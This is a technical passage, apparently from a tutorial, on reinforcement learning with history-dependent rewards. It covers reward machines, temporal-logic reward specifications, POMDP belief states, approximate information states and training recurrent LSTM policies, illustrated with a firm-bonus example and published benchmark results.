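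In words, coffee arrives now, and as of the previous step there had been a request with no delivery since. Thiébaux and colleagues give this pattern for rewarding only the first response to each command.

To translate the formula by hand, we need one fact about "since". The formula "$f$ since $g$" is true now exactly when $g$ is true now, or when $f$ is true now and "$f$ since $g$" was already true one step ago. Let $m$ be the value of "$\neg d$ since $c$" at the previous step, with false as its starting value. Then

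$$r = 1 \text{ if } d \wedge m, \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad m' = c \vee (\neg d \wedge m)$$

These two rules reproduce all eight cells of the coffee table using one bit of memory, $m$, which is false for "no order" and true for "order open".

Other formulas need far more memory. Suppose the robot earns a reward for a delivery exactly ten steps after a request. The program has to track which of the last ten steps contained a request, which makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. If the reward is instead for a delivery within ten steps of a request, the program only has to track the time since the latest request, which takes 11 values: one to ten steps, or longer than that. Thiébaux and colleagues note that, in the worst case, even the smallest possible machine grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

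The 1997 method of Bacchus and colleagues adds a variable for each part of the formula that refers to the past, and checks that the program can update all of them from one step to the next. It relies on a planning algorithm that can ignore variables when they do not matter, rather than trying to keep the number of combinations small. If bad weather makes a delivery too risky to attempt, for example, the planner can ignore how long ago the order came in.

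Thiébaux and colleagues wanted a translation for planners that search forward from a starting state and build only the states they reach. They chose a logic that looks to the future and added a symbol, \$, that means "the agent receives the reward now". To reward only the first time that $g$ is true, a designer can write

$$\neg g\ \text{until}\ (g \wedge \$)$$

The program gives a reward only when the formula could not be true without one. After each step, it rewrites the formula into whatever must be true from the next step on, and the rewritten formula serves as the memory. As long as $g$ is false, the formula stays the same. The first time $g$ is true, the agent must receive the reward. After that, nothing is left to satisfy, so later occurrences of $g$ earn no reward.

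Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, objected that many formulas with the \$ symbol do not describe sensible rewards. They used standard logics for finite sequences and gave a reward at each step where the history so far satisfies a formula. The more expressive of their two logics, LDLf, includes regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. The coffee reward becomes the pattern "any steps, then a request, then any number of steps without a delivery, then a delivery". LDLf can also express rewards that the past-looking logic cannot, such as a reward at every second step for as long as a light has been on since the start. A machine with three states can handle this reward.

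The translation has two stages, each of which can increase the automaton's size exponentially. The first produces an automaton that may be in several states at once, and the second converts it into one that is always in a single state. The final size can therefore be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although Brafman and colleagues say that it is usually manageable. A standard algorithm then reduces the result to the smallest equivalent automaton.

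If there are several reward formulas, the program can build and shrink a separate machine for each one. Brafman and colleagues proved that the combined machine is also as small as possible, provided that the program keeps the rewards for different formulas separate. But it can still be large. If the robot takes separate orders from ten people, each person needs a two-state machine, and the combined machine has 1,024 states.

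### Learning for every machine state at once

An algorithm that treats the product as an ordinary MDP has to learn about each machine state separately. Suppose the robot delivers coffee when no order is open and earns nothing. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the entry for "no order". But the program has the machine's rules, so it can compute that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 if an order had been open.

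Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with events $\sigma$, the program updates an entry for every machine state $\bar u$, whichever one the machine was actually in:

$$Q(s,\bar u,a) \leftarrow Q(s,\bar u,a) + \alpha\left[\,\delta_r(\bar u,\sigma) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',\delta_u(\bar u,\sigma),a') - Q(s,\bar u,a)\,\right]$$

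This is valid because the machine state does not affect the environment, so the robot would have reached the same $s'$ in any machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that CRM with a table converges to the best policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

Their earlier method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM, 2018), keeps a separate value function for each machine state. With tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. Both need a learning algorithm that can use experience from a different policy, as Q-learning can. REINFORCE cannot use the extra updates because it learns from complete episodes of its current policy.

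Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The robot received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, minus a small penalty for the force it used, and each episode lasted 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the agent with CRM completed about 9 laps per episode. The same learning algorithm without CRM also observed the machine state, which served as a memory of earlier events, but it was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

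A third method splits the task into one subtask for each transition of the machine and learns a policy for each subtask. With this method, the robot completed about 6 laps. The method trains each policy to reach the next point as fast as possible, so the robot ran past the point at full speed and lost time turning round, whereas the agent with CRM learned to slow down before the turn.

CRM helps less when behaviour in one machine state is of little use in another. In a second HalfCheetah task, the robot had to pass a series of points in one direction and received a reward of 1,000 only at the last one. Running towards an early point never produces the final reward in any machine state, so the extra updates add little new information. CRM reached the last point in some runs but was unreliable, while the method with subtasks reached it in under 90 steps. CRM also requires more computation because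 it makes one update per machine state at each step.

A known machine can also supply shaping rewards automatically. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose the events. They solve this MDP and use the negative of each state's value as its potential. In one of their tasks, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot gets an extra 0.09 for each step it spends without coffee and 0.1 for each step it spends with it. The best policy stays the same because the potentials cancel, but individual rewards can look odd. For example, breaking a decoration ends the task and gives an extra 0.9 or 1. Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in grid worlds but not in the continuous tasks.

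### Learning the environment only once

Trapasso and colleagues take the separation between environment and machine further with QR-Max. This algorithm builds on R-Max, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. R-Max counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a threshold, R-Max assigns the action the highest possible return, which encourages the agent to try it.

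If R-Max runs on the product, it has to learn the effect of each action again for every machine state. For example, a robot that has learned how its wheels behave when no order is open has to relearn this when an order comes in. QR-Max avoids this by modeling the environment's transitions $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which are the same in every machine state, separately from the machine's transitions. In this version, the machine's transitions depend only on the current machine state and the environment's next state $s'$.

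The difference shows in how many observations each algorithm may need before its model is complete:

$$\text{R-Max: } |S|\,|U|\,|A|\,m \qquad\qquad \text{QR-Max: } |S|\,|A|\,m_E + |S|\,|U|\,m_U$$

The thresholds $m$, $m_E$ and $m_U$ are the numbers of observations required for each entry. A machine transition needs only one observation because the machine is deterministic, so $m_U = 1$. With 100 locations, 4 actions, 10 machine states and $m = m_E = 39$, the value Trapasso and colleagues used for the environment, R-Max may need 156,000 observations and QR-Max 16,600.

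Trapasso and colleagues also proved a guarantee for QR-Max. Call the QR-Max total above $N$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H N}{p}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}, \qquad p = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2R_{\max}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps after which discounting makes further rewards negligible, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The Q-learning theorems guarantee the best policy only in the limit, whereas this theorem bounds the total number of bad steps.

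The algorithm was tested on delivery tasks in grid worlds where actions sometimes had unintended results. The table gives the average number of steps before its policy became statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

| Task | QR-Max | QR-Max, rules known | R-Max | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a letter, then coffee, deliver both (10×10) | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| Office with walls and fragile objects (12×9) | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
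| Maze with a good and a poor coffee machine (15×15) | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

The basic version of QR-Max observes the current machine state but has to learn the machine's rules. It needed 3 to 11 times fewer steps than R-Max. The advantage of one to two orders of magnitude given in the paper's introduction fits only the version that knows the rules and can update every machine state at once. In the maze, the agent earned 1 for coffee from the nearer coffee machine and 1,000 for coffee from the better one. QRM kept using the nearer coffee machine for millions of steps. R-Max did not, so QRM's poor result there comes mostly from its weaker exploration.

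A variant of QR-Max handles continuous states by grouping similar ones into buckets. It came close to the best performance in about 50 episodes, while a deep Q-network needed more than 500. Its guarantee holds only if the states in each bucket really are similar.

QR-Max would not help the firm, because its machine reads only the environment's next state, which for the firm is always the same.

### What a reward machine cannot do

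A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count without limit. Suppose the robot should earn one reward for each request, however many requests pile up. A machine with four states can track up to three open requests but must ignore a fourth. A numerical memory variable that goes up by 1 with each request and down by 1 with each delivery has no such limit.

Someone also has to supply the labelling function. This is easy in a grid world, where the program knows the robot's exact position, but a real robot may have to recognise a delivery from camera images. A mistake can have lasting effects. If the detector misses a delivery, the machine stays in "order open", and the robot earns a reward for delivering another coffee that nobody wants.

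### Machines from plain language

Language models can now help design reward machines. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model read descriptions of 12 tasks, such as picking up a red box, then a green one, then a blue one. For each task, it chose the events and then wrote a reward machine. In 114 of 120 runs, the machine behaved exactly like an expert's on every sequence of events. The other six machines were malformed. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 machines were correct.

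The model also replaced the hand-written labelling function, estimating from images which events had happened. Agents then learned from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The table compares their success rates with those of the best method without a reward machine. Two of the three methods without a machine used the same model to estimate progress or success on the whole task, and the third imitated the recorded behaviour.

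| Task | Best without a machine | With a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Visit six objects in a set order of colours (grid) | 0% | 98% |
| Put a cube into a drawer (robot arm) | 6% | 87% |
| Close a drawer and a window, then lock both (robot arm) | 10% | 53% |
| Pick up three balls in order and avoid boxes (3D) | 18% | 56% |

Experts wrote the finite-state machines these agents learned with, so the success rates measure how well the image labels worked, not how well the model wrote machines. In the locking task, agents with perfect labels succeeded 97% of the time. Agents with the model's labels did worse, mostly because the model had trouble recognising a closed drawer or window.

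### Partial credit and events that take time

A machine that rewards only a completed pattern can leave the agent without a signal for a long time. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a logic in which formulas have values between 0 and 1. For a pole balanced on a cart, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls steadily to 0 as it tilts to 0.209 radians. The value of "$f$ and $g$" is the smaller of their values, and the value of "eventually $f$" is the highest value of $f$ so far. The machine stores these numbers in registers, and its size grows linearly with the length of the formula.

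They compared graded rewards with true-or-false rewards and with each environment's built-in rewards, using a separate measure of how much of the task the agent completed.

| Environment | True or false | Graded | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 5% | 95% | 99% |
| Pendulum | 45% | 72% | 74% |
| Mountain Car | 37% | 42% | 40% |
| Frozen Lake (grid) | 62% | 59% | 59% |
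| Taxi (grid) | 47% | 53% | 71% |

Graded rewards helped most in tasks with continuous movement. In grids, the distance to the goal can mislead an agent because this measure does not account for obstacles. The original rewards did better in several environments, partly because some of them used information that the agent could not observe.

Adalat and Belardinelli define the product as the environment's state and the machine's state, without the registers. But the reward can depend on a register, such as one that stores the highest value so far. Anyone who reuses the method should therefore check whether the agent also needs to observe the registers.

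*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) keeps an ordinary reward machine but defines its events using a logic of measured signals. An event can then last several time steps, such as driving too close to another car for ten steps. In one task, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door. On a 12×12 grid, agents with the machine averaged a reward of 0.98, compared with 0.20 for agents using the same algorithm with the environment's usual reward. On a 7×7 grid, both averaged 0.97. Each method had only five training runs, and the two groups learned from different rewards, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the added memory.

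One cart-pole task shows how an event with a duration can correct a badly balanced reward. The cart had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right, with the pole upright throughout. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents stayed on the left and kept earning 2 per step. A second machine was therefore added to end the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. Without this machine, some of the ten training runs stayed at a total reward of around 800. With it, all ten reached about 3,000.

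## Treating the problem as partially observable

A designer can add last quarter's profit to the state only if they know that the bonus depends on it and can compute it. When either condition fails, it helps to treat last quarter's profit as a real part of the world that the agent can't see and has to infer.

### States, observations and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov process whose state the agent sees only in part. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in the true state $x$, the environment moves to a new true state $x'$, and the agent receives an observation $z$. The probability $P(x',z \mid x,a)$ depends only on $x$ and $a$. The reward is also Markov when written in terms of the true state.

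The same observation may fit several true states, so the agent keeps a belief state $b$, which gives the probability of each true state in light of everything the agent has observed and done. After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(x') = \frac{\sum_x P(x',z \mid x,a)\,b(x)}{\sum_{x''}\sum_x P(x'',z \mid x,a)\,b(x)}$$

The numerator is the probability of reaching $x'$ and observing $z$, and the denominator is the probability of observing $z$. The formula uses the old belief, the action and the observation, but nothing earlier. The belief is therefore a Markov state, and an agent that knows the model can solve a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The drawback is that beliefs are continuous, since even with two true states, the probability of one can be any number between 0 and 1.

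### The firm as a POMDP

We call what the firm's agent observes each quarter "the market", which never changes in our example. The true state is the pair (market, last quarter's profit). The reward is Markov in this state, but the agent observes only the market.

Any NMRDP with a memory variable $m$ converts to a POMDP in the same way. The true state is $(s,m)$, the observation is $s$, and the transitions are those of the augmented state.

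The firm is an easy special case because the agent knows its own actions and knows that the previous profit counts as 3 at the start. The probability that last quarter's profit was 1 is therefore 1 after L and 0 after H. Since the belief is always 0 or 1, it holds the same information as $m$, and the POMDP reduces to the augmented problem, whose best policy alternates L and H. The same reduction works whenever the agent knows the reward rule and the memory's starting value, and observes everything used to update the memory.

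### When the agent cannot be certain

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the bonus rewards beating last quarter or the quarter before last. The true state then includes which rule applies, and the agent can hold a belief about that too. If it has always played H, it has received 3 every quarter and learned nothing about the rule. Playing L and then H identifies the rule, because the H pays 8 under one rule and 3 under the other. The agent gives up 2 in profit by playing L, partly in exchange for this information. This method needs a list of candidate rules with a probability for each.

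The agent may also know the rule but not observe its inputs. If the bonus depends on last quarter's customer complaints, and complaints go straight to the owner, the agent can only estimate them.

Finally, the memory may change at random. Suppose the agent earns a bonus for beating a profit standard that starts at 3. After each quarter, the owner privately tosses a coin and, on heads, replaces the standard with the latest profit. The agent observes its rewards but not the coin. Let $b$ be the probability it assigns to the standard now being 1.

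| Action | Reward | Probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 | $(1+b)/2$ |
| H | 8 | $b$ | $1/2$ |
| H | 3 | $1-b$ | $0$ |

L gives a reward of 1 under either standard, so the agent learns nothing about the standard from it, but choosing L may lower the standard. The reward from H shows what the standard was. If that reward is 3, the old standard and the latest profit are both 3, so the coin makes no difference and the agent is again certain of the standard.

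The best policy is to play L when $b=0$ and H otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, its values satisfy $V(0) = 1 + 0.9\,V(1/2)$ and $V(1/2) = 5.5 + 0.45\,V(1/2) + 0.45\,V(0)$, so $V(0)$ is about 37.9 and $V(1/2)$ is about 41.0. The agent keeps playing H as long as it earns 8, and plays L once after each 3. It averages 4 per quarter, while strict alternation averages 3.67. An agent that remembered only its last action could not follow this policy, because that action is H whether the agent has just earned 8 or 3.

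### A memory that affects only rewards

In most POMDPs, the hidden part of the state also affects what happens next. For example, a robot with a hidden fault in one wheel will drift to the left. In an NMRDP, the environment changes the memory and the memory changes the reward, but the memory never changes the environment, so $P(s' \mid s,m,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)$.

This removes some of the usual difficulties. The agent can predict the next observation from the current one, so a wrong belief about $m$ does not affect its model of the environment. It can also learn that model once and reuse every observed transition for all values of $m$, as QR-Max and the counterfactual updates for reward machines do.

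But the same structure makes hidden memory harder to detect. The robot's drift reveals its faulty wheel, whereas in the market only the rewards reveal the owner's coin toss.

Human judges may also fit this structure. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) studies learning from human feedback when the judge has an internal state. The observed states have Markov transitions, but the judge's internal state may not, so the model covers more than POMDPs.

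*Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the one-way structure. A recommender system asks a user to rate items. The user's hidden engagement $g$ changes after each question as $g' = \alpha g + \beta u$, where $u$ is 1 for an item the user likes, −1 for one they dislike and 0 for one they don't know. An engaged user is more likely to answer, so $g$ affects what the system observes next as well as its reward. Even so, the system needs only a discounted running sum from the past. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved a bound on the reward lost during learning that grows polynomially with the length of an episode, although the number of possible histories grows exponentially. The system has to learn how much each event adds to the sum rather than learn about each history separately.

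Exact planning is still hard. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that planning in a partially observed process is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Planning in a fully observed process takes only polynomial time. The paper also showed that, even with unlimited computation beforehand, a fast program probably could not choose the best actions while the process runs.

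A small game shows why the one-way structure does not help with this. The agent and chance take turns setting switches in plain view. Before the game, a judge secretly picks one requirement at random from a public list. Each requirement names three switch positions, at least one of which must hold. The agent earns 1 at the end if the final switches satisfy the chosen requirement. The judge's choice never affects the switches. But the agent can be sure of earning 1 only if it has a plan that satisfies every requirement whatever chance does, and deciding whether such a plan exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The firm avoids this difficulty because its agent always knows the memory.

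### What the agent should observe

The belief update needs the environment's probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't have. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, therefore consider agents that act on an agent state, meaning any summary $z$ of the history that the agent updates at each step from its action and the new observation $y$:

$$z_{t+1} = \phi(z_t, y_{t+1}, a_t)$$

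For the firm, adding the previous action to the observation is enough to make the problem Markov again, as long as the program shows H as the previous action in the first quarter.

The previous reward would work equally well. A reward of 8 or 3 means that last quarter's profit was 3, and a reward of 1 means that it was 1. If H sometimes failed and brought a profit of only 1, the agent could still infer the profit from the reward, but not from the action. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) includes past rewards in the history from which an agent builds its states. However, the agent then needs its rewards after deployment too.

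A common choice is to use a fixed window of recent observations and actions, a method called frame stacking. Hutter gives the example of moving objects, whose positions at two consecutive times are enough to work out their velocities. Whether a window is long enough for a bonus depends on how far back in the history the bonus's rule reaches.

| Bonus for beating | Window of past profits the agent needs |
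|---|---|
| Last quarter | 1 |
| The same quarter last year | 4 |
| The best of the last four quarters | 4 |
| A moving average of all results | No exact window, but the error shrinks as the window grows |
| The all-time peak | No window is long enough |

No fixed window of recent quarters is always long enough to recover the peak. Suppose the firm pays 5 for a new record and the record starts at 1, so the first H pays 8 and every later H pays 3. After ten consecutive L quarters, a ten-quarter window cannot show whether the firm ever played H before that. A hundred-quarter window fails in the same way after a hundred L quarters. Keeping track of the running maximum, which is a single number, solves the problem.

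*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a related case, in which an agent makes $k$ attempts at a task and only the best one counts. A policy that depends only on the current state, the step and the attempt number can do worse than the best policy by a constant factor. The paper's compressed history consists of the current state, the best result so far and the running return of the current attempt.

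### The cost of an imperfect summary

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define when a summary of the history loses nothing that matters. An information state $z_t$ must meet two conditions for every history $h_t$ and action $a_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t,a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid z_t,a_t], \qquad \Pr(z_{t+1} \mid h_t,a_t) = \Pr(z_{t+1} \mid z_t,a_t)$$

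To be an information state, a summary of the history must predict the reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. These two conditions extend the two checks for a memory variable to cases where the agent remains uncertain. The best policy based on an information state is as good as the best policy based on the full history.

The belief state is always a sufficient summary of the history, but a simpler one may exist. If the agent learns the state of its environment several steps late, it needs only the latest reported state and the actions it has taken since that state occurred. For a machine that wears out unseen between inspections, the state after the last inspection and the time since are enough. Computing this summary doesn't require knowing how fast the machine wears, so a standard learning algorithm can use it directly.

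An approximate information state meets the two conditions with some error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in predicting the expected reward. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in predicting the next summary, which we can measure by adding up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities. If the agent plans with these predictions, it loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

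compared with the best policy that uses the full history, where $R$ is the range of the predicted rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 1 and 8, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 costs at most 0.2, but a $\delta$ of 0.01 may cost as much as 6.3.

Suppose the summary consists of the observed state and a memory that the agent updates by a fixed rule from states and actions. Because of the one-way structure, an agent that knows the environment's transitions can predict the next summary exactly, even if the memory is the wrong one for the reward. So $\delta$ is zero, and only the reward error counts.

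Suppose a bonus equals profit minus a target that moves halfway towards each new profit. An agent that remembers the last ten profits knows the target except for the part from earlier quarters, which has a weight of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Profits lie between 1 and 3, so if the agent assumes an old target of 2, its reward error is at most 0.001 and its loss at most 0.02. With five profits, the limit on the loss is about 0.6. For the all-time peak, however, the bonus for H may be 8 or 3 after a long run of L quarters, so for a window of any length the error is at least 2.5 and the limit on the loss is at least 50.

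The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound, as it was for the firm without memory. The bound is more useful as a guarantee when the errors are small than as an estimate of the loss when they are large. It also depends on the worst error over all histories, while training usually reduces the average error, so a summary with a low training loss may still fail on a rare history that matters.

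### Memory in a fully observed environment

An agent that observes the full state can still need memory if its program compresses that state too much. *On learning history-based policies for controlling Markov decision processes* (Patil, Mahajan and Precup, 2024) gives an example with four states and three actions. State 3 carries a large penalty, state 2 a reward of 1, and the other two a small penalty. The policy receives only a feature with two possible values.

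If the feature depends only on the current state, two values are too few for an agent that starts in state 3, because the agent needs a different action in each of states 0, 2 and 3 to leave at once and never return. Patil and colleagues write that no two-valued feature of the current state can keep the agent out of state 3, but their transition tables support this only when the agent starts there. An agent that starts elsewhere can avoid state 3 with one feature value for states 0 and 1 and the other for states 2 and 3.

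A feature that depends on history works from every known starting state. Each action leads to one of two next states, so one bit per step is enough to identify which one occurred. An agent that remembers its previous state can therefore always work out its current one. For the general case, Patil and colleagues proved a bound of the same form as the one above. For history-dependent rewards, this means that adding $m$ to the state does not help if a later stage of the program discards it during compression.

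### Hidden states as well as hidden memory

Some problems have both a hidden environment state and a history-dependent reward. *Enabling Markovian Representations under Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, León and Malvone, 2022) showed how to turn such a problem into an ordinary POMDP by adding labels that record the relevant history. But the labels may reveal information the agent could not have known.

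In their example, the agent starts in state $s_1$ with probability 0.3 or in $s_2$ with probability 0.7, and the two look the same to it. It then moves to $s_3$, where it can choose to go to either $s_1$ or $s_2$. It earns 1 if it ends in a different state from the one it started in. Its best policy is to assume that it started in $s_2$ and go to $s_1$, which earns 0.7 on average. If a designer makes the reward Markov by labeling $s_3$ with the previous state, and shows this label to the agent, the agent can earn 1 every time, but with a policy that it cannot follow in the original problem.

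The same mistake is easy to make in a simulator, where the program knows the true state and can compute any memory variable from it. The variable may be part of the hidden state, but the agent should observe it only if the agent can also compute it after deployment. Belardinelli and colleagues rule out this mistake by requiring the original and extended problems to give the same expected rewards for the same sequence of beliefs. They proved that, under this condition, the best policy for the extended problem is also best for the original one.

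Their formula for these expected rewards can give the wrong value, because it multiplies the agent's beliefs at different steps as if the hidden states were independent. Suppose a hidden coin is equally likely to show heads or tails and is never turned over, and the reward is 1 if it shows the same side at two consecutive steps. The true expected reward is 1, but the formula gives 0.5. An agent that keeps a joint belief about the hidden state and the memory, $b(s,m)$, avoids this error, because the belief update preserves the dependence between them.

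## Training a recurrent LSTM policy

A recurrent neural network can learn a summary of the history when neither the environment's probabilities nor the reward rule is known. An agent needs the probabilities to update a belief, and a designer needs the rule to write a memory variable. The network keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it at each step from its old value and the new input. A recurrent policy chooses actions based on this hidden state, which is therefore an agent state with a learned update rule. The most common choice has long been the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network with learned gates that control what it keeps from past inputs.

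### How the gates store one bit

At each step, the LSTM combines the input $x_t$ with its previous output $h_{t-1}$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{(candidate)}\\
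c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{(cell)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(output)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ gives values between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ gives values between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$. The cell $c_t$ holds the memory, and $c_t$ and $h_t$ together make up the hidden state.

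The firm's agent needs one bit, which is whether last quarter was low. Let $x_t$ be +1 after L and −1 after H, with −1 in the first quarter. A single cell is enough if training arrives at these settings:

- the candidate is close to $x_t$;
- the input gate is close to 1, so the new bit enters the cell;
- the forget gate is close to 0, so the bit from the quarter before does not mix with it;
- the output gate is close to 1, because the agent needs the bit at once.

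With a forget gate of 0.007 and input and output gates of 0.993, $h_t$ is about 0.75 after L and −0.75 after H. A policy that plays H with probability $\sigma(10h_t)$ then plays H more than 99.9% of the time after L and less than 0.1% of the time after H, so it alternates. This hardly requires memory, since the input already contains the last action, and an ordinary network with the same input would do as well.

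A bonus for beating the all-time peak needs the opposite forget gate setting. If the peak starts at 1, the first H earns a reward of 8 and every later H earns 3. The cell must store the first H and hold it through any number of L quarters, so the input gate should open only after H. The forget gate should stay near 1, and it must be closer to 1 the longer the cell has to hold the bit.

| Forget gate | Memory left after 10 steps | Memory left after 200 steps |
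|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | practically none |
| 0.9 | 35% | practically none |
| 0.99 | 90% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 82% |

An untrained forget gate with weights near zero outputs about 0.5, so programmers often initialize its bias $b_f$ to a positive value. The designer should also rescale profits if they can be large, because $\tanh(c_t)$ is 0.995 for a record of 3 and 0.999 for a record of 4, so the two records have almost the same effect on the gates.

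With only two profit levels, the agent should play H whether or not it has set the record, so the policy does not need the bit. The value function still needs it because always playing H is worth 35 before the first H and 30 after it.

### Backpropagation through time

The program trains the weights with backpropagation through time. It runs the network forward over a recorded sequence, computes the loss at each step, and applies the chain rule backwards from the last step to the first. Because the same weights act at every step, the program sums the gradient contributions from all steps.

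If we leave aside the indirect effects through $h$, the cell at step $t$ influences the cell at a later step $T$ by

$$\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial c_t} = f_{t+1} \odot f_{t+2} \odot \cdots \odot f_T$$

The percentages in the table are therefore also the share of the learning signal that travels back from the last step to the first. A simpler recurrent network without gates multiplies the signal at each step by a factor that depends on its weights. A factor of 0.9 leaves 0.003% of the signal after 100 steps, and a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger. An LSTM can keep the factor near 1, but the indirect effects can still grow very large, so many programs also cap the size of the gradient.

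This signal determines what the network learns to remember. The return or the value estimate, not this signal, gives L credit for the bonus in the next quarter, as in any other policy.

Backpropagating over long sequences takes a lot of memory and time, so most programs cut episodes into segments of a fixed length. Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* that the gradient across a segment boundary is then always zero, and they found that the truncated gradient is often a poor approximation of the true one. Suppose the firm plays H once, then L for 200 quarters, then H again. With segments of 64 quarters, no segment contains both H quarters, so the network cannot learn to connect them from this episode.

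The network may still learn the connection from shorter gaps and apply it to longer ones. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) cites evidence that LSTMs can do this. But a forget gate of 0.99 keeps 53% of the record after 64 quarters, which may be enough to fit the training segments, and only 13% after 200. A designer can test for the problem by measuring performance at different gaps. A sharp drop just beyond the segment length suggests truncation is the cause.

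The program can carry the hidden state from one segment to the next even though the gradient stops at the boundary. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) trains robot policies this way. After each update, the program starts the next segment from the previous segment's final hidden state, and it resets the state only when the episode ends. The policy can then use information from earlier segments, but it still gets no direct signal about how to store it.

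### Inputs and networks

A recurrent policy usually receives the current observation and often the previous action and reward. In the firm example, the observation never changes. Without the previous action, the hidden state would go through the same values in every episode whatever the agent did, so the policy could use it only to count quarters, playing L in odd ones and H in even ones. If the agent played L by chance in an even quarter, it would play L again in the next quarter, although H would pay 8.

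The previous reward matters as an input when actions do not reveal the memory, as with the owner's private coin toss. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) found that it can help in other tasks too. In one, a simulated walking robot observed positions but not velocities, and adding past rewards to its inputs raised its return from 982 to 1,345. But *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2022) found a slight benefit from the previous action and none from the previous reward in a task of carrying out commands in order. If a policy ignores an event that affects the reward, the designer should first check whether any input shows that event.

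The policy and the value function both need memory, since a critic that cannot observe last quarter's profit can train the firm's policy to play H every time. The two networks can share an LSTM or have one each. Sharing saves computation, but Ni and colleagues found that their shared version failed to learn either of two simple tasks, probably because the critic's gradient was much larger than the policy's and overwhelmed it. Logging the two gradients separately would show whether one is much larger. Their result concerns methods that learn from old data. Pleines and colleagues shared one recurrent layer in a method that learns from recent data, and it solved some of their memory tasks.

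### Hidden states in old data

When the program samples a sequence from the middle of an episode in the replay buffer, it must decide what the LSTM's hidden state was at the start of that sequence, a problem that memoryless agents do not have.

Starting each sequence from a zero state is simplest, but it can bring back the original problem. With the all-time peak, some sequences begin before the first H and others after it. If they all start from the same zero state, the first H in a sequence sometimes gives a reward of 8 and sometimes 3, so Q-learning again averages two different situations.

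The program could replay each episode from its beginning with the current weights, which gives the right hidden state but takes the most computation. It could instead store the hidden state from when the agent acted, but that state may be stale because the network has since changed and may now use the same cell for something else. Or it could "burn in" the network by running it over some of the preceding steps without training on them. One step of burn-in is enough for the bonus on last quarter's profit, but no fixed number of steps is always enough for the all-time peak.

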